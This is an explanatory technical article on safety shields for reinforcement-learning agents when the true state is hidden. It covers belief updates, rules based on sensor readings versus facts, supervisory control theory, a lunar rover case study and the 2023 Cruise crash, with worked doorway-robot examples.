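# Safety shields under partial observability and agent influence on sensors

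## What is a safety shield, and what must it know to work?

A safety shield is a runtime component that restricts an agent to actions judged safe under a given model of its environment. Most shields are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward and some information about the environment's new state, and over many rounds learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Trial and error works badly when an error can be as serious as driving off a cliff, so a shield blocks the actions judged unsafe and lets the agent learn from the others.

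The idea of a shield began outside machine learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in the November issue of *Communications of the ACM*, traces it to 2015 work on reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond continually to their inputs. The survey credits a 2017 article on shield synthesis with bringing the idea to reinforcement learning. In the same year, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at the AAAI conference in 2018) set out a full construction for learning agents, with proofs and experiments. The algorithms are now well established, but the practical record is short. Shielded agents started out in computer games, and the survey calls the recent uses in robotics and autonomous driving first steps.

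### The loop, and how it differs from a penalty

A preemptive shield acts before the agent does. At every time step it removes the unsafe actions from the list of available ones, and the agent picks from the rest. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has picked from the full list, and replaces the chosen action with a safe one if it is unsafe. Preemptive shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several standard algorithms have such a version. Post-posed shielding works even on a trained agent that follows a fixed policy.

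An alternative to a shield is to subtract reward whenever the agent does harm, so that it learns to avoid harm. But the agent has to enter the bad state in at least some runs before the penalty can change its behaviour. Even then, safety is only one term in the sum that the agent maximises, and Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this allows trade-offs between safety and performance. A shielded agent cannot make these trade-offs because the shield blocks unsafe actions.

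Small experiments support this. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards, and the one trained with large penalties never reached the shielded robot's top score. In their driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the run ended. In the survey's own demonstration, a delivery drone must avoid a hostile drone. The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions only after many of them, while the shielded agent had none and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

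Shields can also reduce performance. In the survey's second demonstration, wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5% per cell, and the shield blocks any action after which the lowest achievable risk of a crash within 20 steps exceeds a set limit. With the limit at zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building and received a lower reward. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster than the unshielded drone and received a higher reward, but it also committed some safety violations.

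A designer can combine the two methods by letting a post-posed shield correct an unsafe choice and then punishing the agent for making it. The agent learns to avoid the action without ever doing harm. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### The original shield reads the true state

Alshiekh and colleagues describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a hot-water tank, for example, the state is the water level and the valve position, and the actions are opening and closing the inflow.

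The tank, also their worked example, shows why a shield has to plan ahead. It holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every switch. The shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank dry three seconds later.

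An algorithm finds these limits by treating safety as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses any outcome the model permits. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, from which some policy is certain to meet the safety specification. A shield allows an action exactly when every possible outcome lies inside the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that no allowed sequence of actions breaks the specification. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation.

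The proof assumes that at each step the shield receives a label of the current state, given by a function $f$. For the tank, the labels are "below 1 litre", "from 1 to 99" and "above 99". The label is computed directly from the true state, so it cannot be wrong because a float sticks or a gauge misreads. The theorem concerns the sequence $f(s_0), a_0, f(s_1), a_1, \dots$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the states the environment was actually in. The paper also defines the agent's "observation" at time $t$ as the state $s_t$ itself.

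Their experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest* shows this dependence. The agent steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out and must not surface early with no divers aboard. The agent sees only screen images, but the experimenters computed the shield's inputs (depth, oxygen and number of divers) from the simulator's internal state. The shielded submarine never broke either rule, but a robot outside a simulator has no such internal state to read.

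Besides the state, the shield needs a model of what each action can lead to. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of the method but argue that it is unavoidable, since without a model there is no way to tell which actions to forbid. The model can be coarse and doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must cover everything that can actually happen. If the tank does something the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield no longer has a reason to block any action.

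Könighofer and colleagues also exclude perception from what a shield can guarantee. A shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Their basic treatment assumes a shield that "knows the precise state", and they list partial observability among the extensions. Much recent work stays close to this basic case. Le Court et al. (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove strict guarantees for an MDP whose safety-relevant dynamics are known. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single call in a Python training script generates the model from a simulated grid world, and a program computes the shield from that model once, before training begins. This removes most of the modelling work, but in a setting where the software already holds the true state.

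### A robot at a doorway

A small example shows what changes when the shield is not given the state. A robot stands at the doorway to a corridor, which is occupied by a person with probability 0.2. The robot can wait or enter, and the harm is entering an occupied corridor. A detector above the door reports "person" with probability 0.9 if the corridor is occupied and 0.05 if it is clear. The corridor's occupancy does not change while the robot waits.

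This problem is trivial for the original shield, which reads "occupied" or "clear" and blocks "enter" when it reads "occupied". It uses neither the detector nor the 0.2 figure.

Carr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of specification that a shield can enforce. An *avoid specification* names a set of bad states and requires that the agent reach them with probability zero. For example, the robot must never be in the corridor together with a person. A *reach-avoid specification* adds a set of target states that the agent must reach with probability one, such as the far end of the corridor. The target states matter because a robot that waits forever satisfies the avoid specification. A shield cannot make the robot go to the far end, but it can keep the robot out of states from which the far end is unreachable.

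Rules also differ in when they apply. A *trajectory invariant* is a condition that must hold at every step of a run, whatever the agent does. Examples are "the tank never holds less than 1 litre" and "the robot and a person are never in the corridor at the same time". A *state-triggered rule* forbids or requires an action whenever a stated condition holds, as in "if the corridor is occupied, do not enter".

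Rocket guidance has a precise version of the second form. *Successive Convexification for Real-Time 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance with State-Triggered Constraints* (Szmuk, Reynolds and Açıkmeşe, 2018) plans landings in which an if-statement switches a constraint on or off, such as a limit on the craft's angle to the airflow that applies only at certain speeds. The paper stresses that the implication runs one way, so the rule imposes no constraint while its condition is false. At the doorway, "if the corridor is occupied, do not enter" does not require the robot to enter a clear corridor or specify what it should do once inside.

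The rule and the invariant agree in the doorway example as described, but they can differ if a person can walk into the corridor from the other end. If the robot enters a clear corridor and a person then walks in, the robot has broken the invariant even though it obeyed the state-triggered rule. A shield for the invariant would have to account for this in advance, as the tank's shield does at 94 litres, and block the robot from entering unless it could get out in time.

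### When the state is hidden

The real robot has only the detector. The standard model for this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent's actions change the state but the agent sees the state only through observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds a POMDP from an MDP by adding a set of possible observations and an *observation function* $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. At the doorway, the observation function consists of the detector's two rates, 0.9 and 0.05, and their complements. Because $O$ can depend on the action as well as the state, the model can represent an agent whose own behaviour affects what its sensors report.

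Since a single observation can mislead, the agent needs a memory. Its *belief* $b$ is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given the history of actions and observations. Before the detector reports anything, the robot's belief is 0.2 for "occupied" and 0.8 for "clear". Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief is all the memory the agent needs: no further detail of the past would tell it anything more about the present state. A component that they call the state estimator updates the belief after each step by Bayes' rule:

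$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum is the probability of reaching $s'$ given the old belief and the action, the factor $O$ weights it by how likely the observation is in $s'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot waits and the detector reports "person". Waiting changes nothing in the corridor, so the sum for "occupied" is simply 0.2, and

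$$b'(\text{occupied}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.22} \approx 0.82.$$

One report has raised the probability that a person is present from 0.2 to about 0.82. It does not rise further because clear corridors are four times as common as occupied ones, and the detector wrongly reports a person in one of every twenty clear corridors. In 100 visits, the detector reports a person 22 times on average, and 4 of those reports are false alarms.

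The tiger problem, described by Kaelbling and colleagues, is a well-known problem similar to this example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100, and listening brings a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. If the agent starts with both sides equally likely, hearing the tiger once raises its belief that the tiger is on that side to 0.85. That is not enough to act on with one move left, when the best policy opens a door only if the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door is at least 0.90. Over a long run, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five.

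The threshold of 0.90 depends on the payoffs, which shows the weakness of relying on a penalty for safety. If the prize rises from 10 to 1,000, an agent with one move left that thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door expects to gain 450 by opening one at random, compared with a loss of 1 for listening. The best policy is then to open a door at once and meet the tiger half the time, even though the tiger is as dangerous as before. A shield would keep the payoffs from determining that decision, but it would need a rule for acting on a belief instead of a state.

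One such rule discards the probabilities. The *belief support* is the set of states that the history has not ruled out, which for the robot at the start is {occupied, clear}. Carr and colleagues define their shield on this set, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise bases its shield on an estimator that tracks the possible states. To keep the support up to date, the designer needs to supply only a *partial model*, which lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities, so an error in the figure of 0.2 does no harm. The drawback is clear at the doorway, where the report "person" moved the belief from 0.2 to 0.82 but left the support at {occupied, clear}, because the detector sometimes reports a person who is not there.

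## How does a rule about sensor readings differ from a rule about the facts?

The robot's rule at the doorway is "if the corridor is occupied, do not enter". Before a shield can apply the rule, a designer has to decide what "occupied" refers to:

- the true state: "if a person is in the corridor, do not enter" (a *fact-based rule*);
- the latest report: "if the detector reports a person, do not enter" (a *reading-based rule*);
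- everything the robot has done and observed so far: "do not enter unless the history establishes that the corridor is clear".

The original shield could use the first version because it received the true state. A shield that receives only reports has to use one of the others. Sebastian Junges's overview *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement* uses the third version, posing the shielding problem as which actions the shield can allow, given an observed trace, and still guarantee the specification. The versions differ even if the detector errs at its stated rates and nobody interferes with it.

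### What the reading-based rule lets through

The detector reports "clear" whenever it does not report a person. It does so in 10% of occupied corridors and 95% of clear ones, so

$$\Pr(\text{reports clear}) = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.02 + 0.76 = 0.78.$$

The reading-based rule therefore permits entry in 78% of visits, and a person is in the corridor in $0.02 / 0.78 \approx 2.6\%$ of those. A robot that enters whenever the rule permits will enter an occupied corridor in 2% of all visits without breaking the rule. An inspector who compared the robot's log with the rule would find no violation, because the log records only the sensor's reports, not whether the corridor was occupied.

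The table gives the outcomes per 1,000 visits for a robot that enters whenever its rule permits.

| The robot enters if | Entries | Entries into an occupied corridor | Waits outside a clear corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| the corridor is clear | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| the detector reports "clear" once | 780 | 20 | 40 |
| the detector reports "clear" twice in a row | 724 | 2 | 78 |
| the history rules out a person | 0 | 0 | 800 |

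The last row applies the history-based rule strictly. Because the detector misses one person in ten, no number of "clear" reports can rule a person out, so the robot never enters. The third row also uses the history but requires only strong evidence. Its figures assume that the two reports err independently. If a dark coat hides someone from the first scan, it will probably hide them from the second too, and then the second report adds little.

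A designer who settles for strong evidence might require that the corridor be clear in at least 99% of entries. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study such requirements and prove that the probability that a condition holds when an agent acts equals the agent's average belief in the condition when it acts. At the doorway, a "clear" report raises the belief that the corridor is clear to 0.974, and a "person" report lowers it to 0.18. Both are below 0.99, so no rule based on a single report can meet the requirement. Two "clear" reports in a row raise the belief to 0.997, which is enough.

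An average of 0.99 could include some entries made on weak evidence, but a result by Zamir and Moses limits how many. If the condition must hold with probability $1 - \varepsilon^2$, then with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ the agent's belief when it acts is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. If the required probability is 99%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the agent's belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of entries.

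### A fact-based rule without exceptions requires knowledge

If the designer requires the fact-based rule to hold without exception, it becomes the strict history-based rule. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing the fact is also a necessary condition for that action. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same local information. This definition refers only to information, so it applies even to a ten-line program.

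Suppose the robot sometimes enters without knowing that the corridor is clear. Then there is a possible situation in which the robot has the same information but a person is inside. Since the robot cannot distinguish the two situations, it can also enter in the second, which would break the rule.

What an agent knows depends on the system around it. In one of Moses's examples, four agents in a line each hold a number, and the first must print the largest. It holds 75 and receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, this message is enough for the first agent to know that 100 is the largest. But if it cannot exclude a fifth agent, it cannot know the largest number even after seeing all four. Likewise, in the doorway example, if the shield's model assumes that the detector never misses a person, one "clear"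 report establishes within that model that the corridor is clear, and the shield will let the robot in. If the model is wrong, the robot will enter some occupied corridors, and the shield will record those entries as safe.

### Some rules cannot be enforced exactly

Control engineers studied the same limit in the 1980s. Supervisory control theory deals with systems that produce sequences of separate events, such as "person arrives", "detector reports clear" and "robot enters". A supervisor can observe some events and disable some, not necessarily the same ones. In *On observability of discrete-event systems*, Lin and Wonham (1988) ask when a supervisor can enforce a given rule by enabling and disabling events based only on the events it observes.

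The answer depends on histories that look alike. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, state the condition in terms of four objects. $K$ is the set of event sequences that the rule permits, and $\overline{K}$ is the same set with every beginning of those sequences added. $L(G)$ contains all sequences that can happen in the system, and $P(s)$ is what remains of a sequence $s$ after erasing the events that the supervisor cannot observe. The rule is *observable* if, for any two histories $s$ and $s'$ in $\overline{K}$ with $P(s) = P(s')$ and any event $\sigma$,

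$$s\sigma \in \overline{K} \;\text{ and }\; s'\sigma \in L(G) \;\Rightarrow\; s'\sigma \in \overline{K}.$$

If two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor and an *observable* rule allows an event after one of them, the rule must also allow that event after the other, provided the event can happen there. The full definition adds a similar condition for completed sequences. A supervisor that enforces the rule exactly exists if and only if the rule is observable and also *controllable*, meaning it never requires the supervisor to prevent an event that the supervisor cannot disable.

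The fact-based rule at the doorway fails this test. If $s$ is "corridor clear, detector reports clear" and $s'$ is "corridor occupied, detector reports clear", the supervisor observes the same report in both, but the rule allows "robot enters" after $s$ and forbids it after $s'$. A supervisor can enforce a stricter or looser rule, but not this one.

The natural fallback is the most permissive enforceable rule that is still safe. With full information, such a rule exists and the original shield computes it. Under partial observation, there is generally no single most permissive one. Suppose there is no detector, and people can reach the corridor only through a side door that the supervisor can lock but not watch. The supervisor can enforce a rule that locks the side door and lets the robot enter, or one that leaves the door unlocked and keeps the robot out. Combining the two would let the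 robot enter as long as nobody has come through the side door, but the supervisor cannot enforce that because it cannot tell whether anybody has. Each of the two enforceable rules permits something the other forbids, so the designer has to choose between people's access and the robot's.

Cai and colleagues restore a unique answer with a stricter condition, *relative observability*. It compares each history with all of its look-alikes in a fixed, wider set, not only those the candidate rule permits. A largest rule that meets this condition always exists, and an algorithm can compute it. If the wider set is everything the merged rule permits, the answer for the side door is to leave it unlocked and keep the robot out. This rules out locking the door, even though a supervisor could enforce it.

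### When no reading arrives

If the detector reports either a person or a clear corridor on every visit, the rules "stop if the detector reports a person" and "enter only if the detector reports the corridor clear" permit the same entries. They differ when no report arrives, for example because a cable has failed. Under the first rule, which is *permit-by-default*, the robot may enter because the detector hasn't reported a person. Under the second, which is *deny-by-default*, the robot waits because the detector hasn't reported the corridor clear.

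Suppose the cable fails in 100 of 1,000 visits, regardless of whether anyone is in the corridor. On the other 900 visits, each rule leads to 18 entries into an occupied corridor. The corridor is occupied on 20 of the 100 visits when the cable fails, and the permit-by-default robot enters each time, which raises its total to 38. The deny-by-default robot stays at 18, but it waits outside a clear corridor 80 times.

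Moses illustrates denying by default with a cash machine. The bank's rule allows the machine to pay only customers with a sufficient balance. One day the machine loses its connection to the bank and does not pay Alice, who has plenty of money. The rule requires this, because a machine that pays customers whose balances it cannot check will sooner or later pay one who has too little.

Silence can also be informative. In a timed version of the puzzle with the four numbers, each message takes one tick, agents forward only numbers larger than any they have sent before, and no agent is more than three steps from the first. If the first agent has received no number above 100 by the third tick, it knows that 100 is the largest. Likewise, if a detector were certain to report anyone in the corridor within one second, a second of silence would show that the corridor was clear. But a broken cable produces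 the same silence, so the inference works only if the shield also knows that the detector is running.

### A lunar rover that acts only on recorded evidence

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, compare the two defaults using a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the steps, and a program called Thoth determines which of them the rover may carry out.

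Thoth keeps a record in which every relevant proposition, such as "the destination stand is empty", is marked true, false or undecided. Apart from trusted facts entered at the start, only measurements can mark a proposition true or false. The foundation model's claims cannot, and neither can the base's inventory list, which may be out of date. After each action, Thoth checks the intended effects against measurements such as the angle of the gripper's jaws, the height of the lift and camera images. If these are inconclusive, Thoth marks the corresponding proposition undecided, even if it was previously marked true or false.

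If the rover can undo an action, the action may go ahead unless the record shows that one of its preconditions is false. An irreversible action may go ahead only if the record shows that all of its preconditions are true. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from an energized unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. If a precondition is undecided, Thoth first orders the quickest set of measurements that would settle it, usually a 5.7-second reading of a serial plate. Permission from Earth is also a precondition, and only a request to the ground can settle it.

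In 21,000 randomised trials with error-free sensors, Thoth never let an irreversible action go ahead on a false precondition. A rule that permits every action by default did so in about 7% of trials. Most of the harm under that rule came from missing rather than false information. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 harmful trials and found that no measurement had addressed the false precondition in 1,405 of them, a measurement had been inconclusive in 616, and a wrong inventory entry had supplied the false precondition in only 12.

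The difference was largest when the rover had to wait for an answer. In all but one of 28,000 trials of a repair that needed permission from Earth, the permit-by-default rule removed the module before the reply arrived. In about half of those trials, the reply would have been a refusal. Thoth never removed the module without a recorded grant of permission.

Denying every action by default also kept the rover safe, but it was slower. The median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 for Thoth. The rover could also get stuck. It can read a serial plate only when its gripper is empty, and to empty the gripper it must put its load on a stand. Under this rule it may do so only if it already knows that the stand is free, and finding that out can require reading a plate. With error-free sensors, 328 trials under this rule ran out of planning attempts,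 and 319 of those had an unsettled question about the gripper or its load. Thoth avoids this problem by letting the rover put its load down on the assumption that the stand is free, because that action is reversible.

Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action goes ahead when a precondition is false, whatever the foundation model proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that the trusted facts entered at the start are true, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing else changes between the last equipment reading and the action. Above all, it assumes that every sensor value and every conclusive judgment is correct, which removes the difference between a reading and a fact. At the doorway, this would mean assuming that the detector never misses anyone, and so assuming away the 20 harmful entries per 1,000 visits.

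Thoth can come closer to meeting the assumption because it can return "undecided" when the evidence is poor. It reached a conclusive judgment on 41% of the effects of removing a module, but across all actions only 0.26% of its conclusive judgments were wrong. Of the values read directly from sensors, 0.72% were wrong. To test how much error the guarantee could tolerate, Huang and colleagues added sensor errors to the randomised trials. They found no harmful actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, 2 harmful actions in 1,000 trials at a rate of 5%, and 4 in 1,000 at a rate of 10%.

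Those results are encouraging, but the measured error rates come from a simulated lunar rover. The trials also drew each error independently, whereas a shadow across a camera's view could spoil several readings at once. Huang and colleagues list correlated visual obstructions among the things still to test.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

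Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the US road safety regulator, explains how the car's software chose its response to a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software was not a shield, but its rule, like the one at the doorway, set a condition about the world that could be checked only through sensors.

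Exponent, an engineering consultancy that the company hired, reconstructed the events in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was on the ground, and only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view of the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified a frontal collision as a side collision. As a result, the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision.

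A map error also contributed to the car driving on. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot. The rule worked as its designers had specified, but the condition it acted on was false. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

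Other evidence was available while the car was moving. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The traction control system registered resistance 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, the car stopped because a mismatch between its wheel speeds put it into a fault state, not because it had recognised a person. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

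Denying by default would not have been enough. Under a rule such as "pull over only if the software reports a side collision", the car would still have moved, because the software did report one. An option to abstain might have helped, because the detections just before the impact were inconsistent. A system like Thoth might have left the point of impact undecided, and the car could then have stayed where it was. However, a stationary car in a traffic lane can obstruct others or cause another collision.

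Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and stated that the car would have remained stationary with the new version. The recall report describes the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so it is unclear whether Cruise improved the classification or changed what the car does when the classification is uncertain.

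## How can a shield guarantee safety when the true state is hidden?

The strict history-based rule kept the doorway robot waiting forever, because the robot can never rule out a person using its detector. A shield built on belief supports enforces this same rule, so it is useful only when the robot can rule states out. Suppose the robot also carries an error-free camera that it can hold around the door frame. Suppose also that a person in the corridor may leave while the robot waits, but nobody can come in.

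The example now has five states:

- O: the robot is at the doorway and the corridor is occupied;
- C: the robot is at the doorway and the corridor is clear;
- X: the robot is in the corridor with a person, which it must avoid;
- F: the robot is at the far end, which is its target;
- D: the robot is back at its depot and cannot come out again.

At the doorway, the robot can wait, look, enter or leave. If it waits, it gets a detector report, and a person in the corridor may leave in the meantime. If it looks, it gets a camera image, and the state doesn't change. Entering changes the state from O to X or from C to F, and leaving changes it to D. The robot can always tell when it is in X, F or D.

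### Tracking the possible states

After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, the robot replaces its old support $B$ with

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(s', a, o) > 0 \text{ and } T(s, a, s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

A state belongs to the new support if it could have followed from some state in the old support and could have produced the observation. This update is Bayes' rule, except that it tracks only whether each probability is above zero.

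The robot starts with the support {O, C}. It waits, and the detector reports "clear". The support stays {O, C}, because the detector sometimes misses a person. The robot looks, and the camera shows a person, so the support shrinks to {O}. It waits again, and the detector reports "person". The support grows back to {O, C}, since the person may have left and the detector sometimes reports a person who is not there. The robot looks again and sees nobody, so the support shrinks to {C}.

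If the robot now waits and the detector reports "person", the support is still {C}. Nobody can have come in, so the report must be a false alarm. The robot may still enter, although a rule based on the latest reading would stop it.

When no state in the model could have produced the observation, the formula returns the empty set, which means the model is wrong. The definitions cover only non-empty supports, so a designer has to add a rule for this case, such as stopping the robot.

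### Computing the winning region by hand

A support is *winning* if some policy that starts from it reaches X with probability zero and F with probability one. Only six of the 31 non-empty subsets of the five states can arise here: {O, C}, {O}, {C}, {X}, {F} and {D}. The algorithm removes supports from this list until only winning ones are left.

1. Strike off {X}, because it contains a state to avoid.
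2. Allow an action only if every support that it can lead to is still on the list. This rules out entering from {O, C} and from {O}.
3. Strike off every support from which no sequence of allowed actions can lead to {F}. This removes {D}.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until nothing changes. With {D} gone, the robot may no longer leave. It can still get from {C} to {F} by entering, from {O, C} to {C} by looking, and from {O} to {O, C} by waiting, so the list stays as it is.

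The winning region is {O, C}, {O}, {C} and {F}. The shield is the list of actions that stay inside it.

| Support | Wait | Look | Enter | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {O, C} | allowed, leads to {O, C} | allowed, leads to {O} or {C} | blocked, could lead to {X} | blocked, leads to {D} |
| {O} | allowed, leads to {O, C} | allowed, leads to {O} | blocked, leads to {X} | blocked, leads to {D} |
| {C} | allowed, leads to {C} | allowed, leads to {C} | allowed, leads to {F} | blocked, leads to {D} |

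A shield for the avoid specification alone has no target, so it would let the robot leave for the depot.

Without the camera, the algorithm removes most of the region. Waiting at {O, C} leads only back to {O, C}, and entering is unsafe, so the algorithm removes {O, C}. It then removes {O}, because waiting there leads only to {O, C}. The robot starts at {O, C}, which is no longer in the region, so no policy can guarantee that it arrives safely. A shield for the avoid specification still exists, but it only ever lets the robot wait or leave.

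### Why the probabilities drop out

This calculation does not use the detector's error rates or the 0.2 chance that someone is in the corridor. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) build their method on the fact that if one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support.

For the avoid half of the specification, this holds because the probability of reaching X is zero exactly when no possible run leads to X, regardless of how likely each possible run is.

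The reach half is less obvious. Suppose a person in the corridor leaves during any one wait with probability $q$, and the robot alternates between waiting and looking. The chance that the person is still there after $n$ waits is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 0.1, this is 0.5% after 50 waits. If $q$ is 0.001, it is still 95% after 50 waits but falls to 0.005% after 10,000. Both go to zero as $n$ grows, so the robot arrives with probability one in either case, even though a run in which the person never leaves is possible.

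This argument gives no limit on how long the robot may take, and it would not work for a goal such as "arrive within 50 waits with probability 0.95", which depends heavily on $q$. It also assumes that the person's chance of leaving never shrinks to zero. If the person stays to guard the corridor, the robot remains safe but may never arrive.

Junges and colleagues also show that every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning, because an agent that has ruled out more states can still follow the same policy. A program therefore needs to store only the largest winning supports. But merging two winning supports does not always produce another winning support. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows which side the tiger is on can safely open the other door. An agent that thinks the tiger could be on either side cannot safely open either door, and because listening sometimes misleads,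 it can never rule out a side.

### Searching through exponentially many supports

A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ supports. The striking-off procedure takes time polynomial in the number of supports, so it takes at most exponential time in $n$. The problem is therefore in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Junges and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a polynomial-time computation can also turn any problem in the class into this one. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can solve this one quickly on every model.

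The number of supports depends less on the number of states than on how many states give the same observation. One of Junges and colleagues' test problems is a maze with only 37 states, in which the agent observes little more than whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The maze has 1.1 billion supports, or about $2^{30}$, as expected if some thirty cells give the same observation. A pursuit problem with 4,232 states has only a tenth as many supports, because its states produce 2,202 different observations.

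To avoid listing the supports, Junges and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or reports that there are none. They start from an earlier method that looks for very simple policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. The formula has a variable $A_{z,a}$ for "the policy may take action $a$ when it observes $z$" and a variable $C_s$ for "the policy can reach state $s$". It requires at least one action for each observation, and it sets $C_s$ to false for every state to avoid. It also includes the condition

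$$C_s \wedge A_{z,a} \Rightarrow C_{s'}$$

for every state $s$ with observation $z$ and every state $s'$ to which $a$ can lead from $s$. Finally, it gives each state a rank and demands that from every reachable state, some allowed action can lead to a state of lower rank. Since only target states have the lowest rank, a path to the target always remains open. Any solution describes a winning policy, and the reachable states that share an observation form a winning support.

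For many supports, the agent needs a policy with memory. In a small example maze from Junges and colleagues, three passages run south from a corridor. The middle passage ends in cheese and the outer two end in traps. The cells halfway down the passages look identical. An agent that starts halfway down an outer passage has to go north, but once it reaches the middle passage it has to go south from a cell that looks the same. No policy based only on the current observation can do both.

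The algorithm builds on what the solver has already found. From the two ends of the corridor, walking to the middle and then going south works. The solver finds this simple policy first, and the algorithm stores it as a shortcut. In the next round, an agent in an outer passage only has to go north and then follow the stored policy. The algorithm keeps adding shortcuts until the solver finds no new winning supports. The final version uses an extended solver that also handles comparisons between numbers, which lets it rank states without a preset limit on path length.

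The method took between 2 seconds and about 12½ minutes to complete each of the twelve test problems, including one with $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports. It can miss part of the winning region, which makes the shield more restrictive but no less safe. Junges and colleagues report that it found the whole region on their test problems. Their exhaustive method finds the whole region whenever it finishes, but it ran out of time or memory on nine of the twelve problems, so it could confirm this result on only three.

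### Goals for which supports are not enough

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) shows that the set of possible states is sufficient for reach-avoid goals, but when the goal concerns what happens infinitely often, relying on that set can make the goal wrongly appear achievable or unachievable.

An analysis that tracks only the support, meaning the set of states the system could be in, can be too optimistic. A simple counterexample has two states and uninformative observations, like a lamp in a sealed room that fails on any given night with probability one half and that nobody can repair. The goal is for the lamp to shine on infinitely many nights. From the first night on, the support is {working, failed}. Rating each support by its best state leads to the conclusion that the goal is met, since "working" is always in the support, but the lamp eventually fails for good with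 probability one. Rating each support by its worst state gives wrong answers on variants of the same example.

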